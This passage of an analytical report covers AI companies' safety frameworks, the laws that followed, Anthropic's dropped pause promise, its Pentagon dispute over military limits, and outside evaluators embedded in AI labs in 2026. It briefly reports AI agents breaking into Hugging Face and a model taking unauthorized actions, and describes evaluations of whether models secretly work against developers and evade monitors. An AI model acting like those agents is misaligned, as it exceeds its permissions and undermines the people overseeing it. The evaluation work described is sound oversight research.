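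The ceiling for risk analysis, by contrast, is only 39%. Nobody has yet shown how to set a measurable limit on acceptable risk from AI, so companies that are behind have less to copy.

OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analysing them (28% to 21%), while Anthropic led on reducing risks and on governance. These results fit better with companies learning from each other, or from the same outside advisers, than with OpenAI only following Anthropic.

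These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Two of the rankings also call for caution. G42 came third, but the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, but another group, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch's scores also cover work outside the frameworks, such as safety research.

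### What companies did after the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had acted on those commitments. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company hired outsiders to attack its models in search of weaknesses. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had acted.

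The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only a few months before the cut-off.

Companies scored best on marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can tell where they came from. The average was 92%, but half the companies made no such material and received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

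The results on information sharing depended on how much companies had to share. All 16 companies belonged to a government-backed AI safety consortium, which was enough for a point. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the others shared non-public information with the government.

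Companies averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. These scores probably reflect actual practice, since a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract many reports. The lowest average, about 17%, was for protecting model weights. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is too high if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) Missing evidence is harder to interpret here, because a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it.

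The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already suited the commitments better. If so, selection explains much of the difference. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the commitments changed the companies' conduct.

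### When a company's own rules get in the way

The Midas Project, a campaign group, records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit of 50% on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in between, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

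In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification meant OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to apply only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no reliable test for.

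Google promised to evaluate a model again whenever an update made it materially better. The same month, it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluation of the earlier model covered the new version, and later said it had run additional tests. It published a model card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week later.

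Gallagher writes as a critic, and the companies dispute at least part of each charge. But in all three cases, the company interpreted its own rule when it had a product ready to sell, and customers and rivals had no way to appeal. On this evidence, frameworks had spread as policy and partly as practice, but compliance was weakest when it would have delayed a launch.

### From company policy to law

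Three sets of public rules now cover much the same ground as the frameworks.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its main requirement, as quoted by METR, is that these companies "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must also cover models used only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

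New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed that June would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's.

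The European Union's voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding on anyone who sells the most capable models there. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Unlike the California law, the code has detailed rules about what the frameworks must contain. A company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

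There is good evidence that legislators drew on company policies. The findings in SB 53 describe publishing a framework as an industry best practice that major developers had already established voluntarily. They add that not every company reported enough, which is why the state made publication compulsory. The EU's requirement for a tier that the model has not yet reached resembles Anthropic's promise in the original RSP to define its fourth safety level before any model reached the third.

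A less flattering reason for the resemblance, according to Gallagher, is that legislators could get a bill passed only by working with what the industry already did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, makes much the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A requirement to have something like an RSP makes up a large part of the most promising laws, but no law comes close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky thinks this is because policymakers care enormously about whether a practice is feasible and find it much easier to require what companies already do.

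Copying company policy into law therefore applied the standard to more developers without making it much stricter. A developer subject to SB 53 can comply with a weak framework as long as it does what the framework says. Anthropic had the strictest voluntary policy, the RSP, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and chose to be legally bound by that instead. Gallagher found this framework much less substantial than the RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

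It is hard to know whether a stricter law would have passed if no company had written a framework. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, when several frameworks already existed. Voluntary policies may have weakened the case for a strict law, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues, or such a law may never have had the votes or the governor's support.

### How much of this Anthropic caused

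Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, but in its announcement it credited ARC Evals (now METR) with "originating and spearheading" the approach. Karnofsky worked with ARC Evals in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. A week after Anthropic published its policy, ARC Evals said that it had been consulting several parties and thought it realistic that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Some of the companies that seemed to follow Anthropic may therefore have been responding to the same pitch.

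OpenAI's announcement fits this explanation. It lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the dangers OpenAI would track. This is METR's term for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. OpenAI already knew METR, which had tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The announcement mentions the White House commitments and the coming British summit but not Anthropic. That omission is weak evidence by itself, since companies seldom credit a competitor.

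Governments were involved from the start too. METR's September 2023 explanation of responsible scaling already links to a California state senator's press release and a speech by Britain's technology secretary that discuss the idea. That month the technology secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) shows that the request covered nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Six companies had replied by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

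Google DeepMind borrowed the British phrase for its first framework, which follows "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", according to *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A footnote in the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to documents from the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The footnote is the clearest sign that a rival had read and used Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic was only one of the five sources.

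The deadline set in Seoul is a better explanation than Anthropic's example for why seven companies published frameworks in 2025. They could have copied Anthropic from September 2023 but did not, and most of them had a framework to publish within months of agreeing to the deadline. Six signatories, however, missed the deadline and remained overdue.

Companies may also have been preparing for regulation. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and California's legislature debated compulsory safety plans throughout the spring and summer of 2024. US federal regulation is a weaker explanation for the 2025 frameworks, because by then the new administration was trying to remove rules for AI companies.

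People moving between organisations could also explain some of the similarities. METR credits much of the original idea to Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the RSP and joined full-time in January 2025. When so few people write the policies, two companies can end up with similar ones without either copying the other.

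The published documents record dates, wording and sometimes sources. They can't show how far OpenAI had got with its own policy before 19 September 2023, or whether its executives hurried because Anthropic had gone first. Internal drafts and messages from that autumn could show both, but none are public.

Anthropic probably influenced the later adopters mostly through governments. When British officials recommended responsible capability scaling in October 2023, they could say that several companies were already putting it into practice. Anthropic had the only complete example. The Seoul commitments then set out the same basic elements for 16 companies. Without Anthropic, METR would probably have found another company to go first, perhaps OpenAI, but officials might not have had a finished policy to point to before the British summit. Anthropic can fairly claim to have made the idea look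 practical early on, but it has much less evidence that competition with it led the other companies to adopt the idea.

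## Two AI commitments tested by competition and government pressure

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published the version of its RSP that dropped the promise to pause. The same day, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense, met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused two days later. It gave up one commitment and kept another in the same week, although its rivals stood to gain from its restraint in both cases.

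### The promise to pause and what replaced it

The original RSP committed Anthropic to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities exceeded the safeguards it had set for them. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, since doing so would add little to the danger. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

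Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025, whatever its rivals do. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every developer protect its weights against theft by governments. Anthropic does not promise to provide that level of protection itself, though its plan for such models includes ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal AI development.

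Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic can miss without having to stop anything. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger that rivals' models already pose.

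An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
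- If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

If Anthropic were level with two rivals, one careful and one careless, neither of its commitments to delay would apply, because it would have no lead and not every rival would be careful. If the careful rival adopted the same rules, it wouldn't have to delay either, because of the careless company. Even three well-meaning companies could all fail to delay, because each could wait for evidence that the other two were already safe.

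Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes since February. In April the company added that it might pause even when none of these conditions applied, and it gave the trustees the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold for being highly capable if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress steady. That could postpone when its commitments to delay take effect.

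### How OpenAI and Google allow for careless rivals

OpenAI and Google had reserved similar freedom a year earlier. Google DeepMind wrote in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in February 2025, that some safeguards do much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It recommended these safeguards to the industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

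OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires the full set of safeguards by default, but OpenAI may relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. If that developer had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep this last promise while doing very little.

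Anthropic began as the strictest of the three companies, but its current policy is closer to Google's than to its own earlier one. On paper, it is also looser than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic can set aside its commitments to delay if the race is close.

The three companies may have taken the exception from the same source, METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies, which had already suggested that developers reserve the right to continue if others rushed ahead. So the exception may have spread through the industry along with the standard.

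### Would a lone pause have helped?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently doubted that any one company could slow development without help from regulators. Kaplan's claim may be too strong, because in Gan's model a lone developer that slows down achieves about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would.

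Holden Karnofsky gives a more detailed defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would need to protect its models against state-backed hackers once the models reached the next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

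Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone into acting. A company can go a long time without being able to show that its model is either safe or dangerous. More than nine months after adding its protections to Claude Opus 4, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if Anthropic had paused during those months, most people would have accused it of raising a false alarm.

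Karnofsky says the promise was also distorting Anthropic's own judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, the company would have to stop, so they felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, and he credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at preventing users from getting round its filters. This suggests that a promise to stop can be useful even if the company never stops.

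Karnofsky denies that a voluntary pause was ever a central aim of the policy, which was meant to push companies to improve their safeguards, build agreement about the risks, and test practices that governments could later require. He argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma (a social dilemma with two players), because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also take advantage of another player's restraint. His argument depends on the stronger claim that these companies would refuse a pause that bound everyone, and he neither names them nor gives evidence that they would refuse.

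Karnofsky has an interest in Anthropic's success. In *We're Not Ready*, an earlier essay on pausing, he disclosed that he was married to the company's president.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Critics of the change mostly object that Anthropic had let people believe in the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, recalls employees justifying their work at a company in the AI race by citing first a supposed commitment not to push the frontier, and later the RSP.

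Much of this is recollection of private conversations, but there is a public record too. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, titled his 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic seemed not to have read the policy. He has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

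The two sides partly agree about pausing. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early was better than breaking the promise quietly later. But he points out that the old exception let Anthropic cross a dangerous threshold only after a careless rival had, while the new policy lets it cross first. He is right if the race is close, but if Anthropic had a clear lead with a highly capable model, the appendix would still require it to wait.

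Max Tegmark blames the companies for not pushing to turn their promises into law. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he says that all of them gave in to their incentives, and that Anthropic stands out because it talked most about safety. GovAI argues more mildly that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should campaign harder for strong regulation.

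Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In 2024 it sought changes that weakened SB 1047, which California's governor later vetoed, but it concluded that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Karnofsky believes there was never enough political support for a law requiring developers to pause. Tegmark would reply that political support depends partly on what the leading companies tell politicians.

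By 2025, the promise to pause had spread to the policies of several other companies, but nobody knows whether any of them would have kept it. GovAI worried that these companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### Two limits on military use

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the military's classified networks, and held a contract worth up to $200 million, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The military could still use Claude for a great deal of other work. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon was using Claude to support the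 bombing campaign in Iran in late March, weeks after the dispute became public.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. At the February meeting he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses a tool it has bought.

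The government's response to Anthropic's refusal went far beyond ending a contract. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label the government had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. In March the Pentagon formally applied the label under two laws. It ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

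Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish a critic. Anthropic won on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

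On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. The judges had "no reason to doubt" its noble intentions, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

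This reasoning could apply to every major AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling. A supplier can now lose military business for building safeguards into its product, even if a court accepts that it acted in good faith.

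In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. Contractors still cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to restrict contractors in this way.

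The two sides still describe the limits differently. Both courts described a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November interview in which the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and software for managing a battlefield.

### What rival companies accepted

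OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, as TPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) recounts. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns and claimed its contract had more safeguards than Anthropic's. But it let the Pentagon use its systems for all lawful purposes, and its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

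By May, Google and xAI (by then part of the rocket company SpaceX) had also agreed to "any lawful use", according to Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including these three, for its classified networks. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, counts an eighth, the software company Oracle.

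Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. In March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Google also signed an agreement with the Pentagon, despite its employees' objections.

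Rivals therefore adopted the standard mainly by endorsing it. OpenAI also wrote part of it into a contract, and Anthropic's refusal is the most likely reason OpenAI said so much about surveillance and weapons in the first days of the agreement. None of the three rivals is known to have given up military business to keep either limit. Their employees adopted the standard more fully than the companies did, but only a few gave up anything for it.

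California used access to its market to make cars cleaner, but the Pentagon used its buying power against a safeguard, by requiring suppliers to sell without it and removing Anthropic, which insisted on it. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic, and other companies could see what might happen to them if they refused too.

### Why Anthropic kept one commitment and not the other

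Anthropic's main argument for giving up the pause applies equally to its military limits. If stopping is pointless when competitors carry on, then refusing a contract is also pointless when OpenAI will sign it the same evening. Anthropic could reply that it can decline to take part in mass surveillance even if it can't prevent it. Not taking part is a weaker reason for a pause, because a pause is meant to lower a risk that other companies can raise again.

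The costs also differed. Anthropic would have imposed a pause on itself, with no obvious end, and rivals could have taken customers from its whole business. The Pentagon imposed the cost of the military limits, and rivals could take only the work that Anthropic lost. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, although no court has confirmed the figure. But the company survived and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, and the dispute brought it new users.

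Keeping the military limits also required less judgement. Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove two restrictions by a certain date, and everyone could see whether it did. Before pausing, Anthropic would have had to decide that its own model was dangerous, based on evidence that might remain unclear for months. Mowshowitz therefore has more hope for a company that takes a particular stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. He says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

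Conditions would have improved Anthropic's promise to pause more than they would have improved its military limits. If Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause only alongside certain named rivals, it would have had no unconditional promise to break, and those rivals would have had a reason to negotiate. Anthropic's 2026 appendix is only partly a commitment of this kind. It describes how the company will respond to competitors, but does not name them, make an offer that another company could accept, or set out a method for checking competitors' safeguards beyond Anthropic's own best judgement.

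For the military limits to hold, Anthropic would have needed OpenAI, Google and xAI to promise not to sell to the Pentagon without the same restrictions. If each had an independent 80% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all three would do so was only about half. A single company that gave in could have taken all the others' contracts. A joint refusal to sell might also have broken competition law. The Pentagon could also have turned to open-weight models, which it can run without the developer's permission. Reflection, one of the seven companies that signed in May, makes such models.

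## Outside evaluators and delayed training at AI companies in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to take another precaution whatever its rivals did. It would let *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company, see its internal systems much as an employee does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day, whereas Google DeepMind had taken eight months to follow Anthropic's first safety framework. But the agreements OpenAI signed in November gave its assessors much less than Altman had promised, and by then all the large American developers were under pressure from a scandal and the White House to accept outside checks.

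### What both companies had already done

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about who should slow AI down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, while OpenAI thought democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks, after two incidents of its own. It was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to product work. *Anthropic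 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the leading companies had by then settled on the word "pacing" for slowing down without stopping.

People in the industry already knew the idea of slowing down when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would let in embedded evaluators, who would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of other companies.

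Amodei put evaluators first because a company cannot otherwise tell whether a rival that promises to slow down is doing so. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, since a company gives up some secrecy and staff time but can keep training at full speed. If a stricter standard can spread by example alone, admitting evaluators had a better chance than most.

Altman accepted much of the reasoning. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas* (2026) reports that he called the older safety frameworks good for their time but said they covered the release of finished models, not what happens during development. He said the new danger was in training, and that OpenAI now wrote a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before each training run it expected to make a model much more capable.

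### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump, the five main American developers and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and a committee of independent directors receives the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency supervises it. The signatories did not specify who the auditors would be or exactly what they would test.

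The steps the accord advocates bear a fairly loose resemblance to Amodei's own, though he called them similar in his November essay. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The accord's four layers look more like the way a public company audits its accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. They don't include employee-like access, which was the unusual part of Anthropic's promise, so an auditor could meet the accord's terms without having a desk at the company or speaking freely to any of its engineers. The White House could as easily have taken the general idea from accounting as from Anthropic.

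The signatories set no deadlines until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each would also aim to have its board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

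Google, Meta and xAI have made outside auditing part of their policies, with a deadline. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind and xAI also supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Trump disagreed with it. Neither that support nor the accord requires any of the companies to give auditors the same access as employees.

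Microsoft has promised less. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Infobae reports that two weeks earlier he had backed a slowdown, provided that a handful of organisations could not control it and that many countries and fields had a say.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

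On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the non-profit that originated responsible scaling policies, were working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they were given company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic's staff may talk to the six METR evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, material protected by legal privilege, and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. When such details matter enough, it generally tries to share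 them after internal approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team is kept separate from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team learns.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction was unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

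Anthropic sorts its outside assessors into three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. Organisations in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations and separate terms for each. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of all four choices and describes the organisations' tasks.

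- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
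- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models as they train. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the terms OpenAI offered.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo, plus staff of three other organisations |
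| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo; METR's first assessment covers one training run |
| Systems open to view | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data, code and monitoring records, depending on the task |
| Talking to employees | As with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | For Apollo and Transluce, mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Right to publish | No permission needed | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what employees told it |
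| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Under the rule about employees, when an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not learn what it was.

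One advantage of OpenAI's programme over Anthropic's is that it brings in several organisations with different methods. At Anthropic, nobody else has enough access to catch a mistake by METR.

### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's staff conversations on Slack. Von Arx said that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that a company can't do this by choosing documents in advance.

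Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have.

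OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. OpenAI is right that no standards exist, but it had METR's proposal and a month-old example at Anthropic to work from. Its assessors still see far more than outsiders usually do, including unreleased models and records of training. OpenAI put outside evaluation into practice without adopting the standard that Altman had endorsed.

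Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect and finds evaluators expensive and annoying to accommodate.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report came from a separate project that began before Amodei's pledge. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It takes donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

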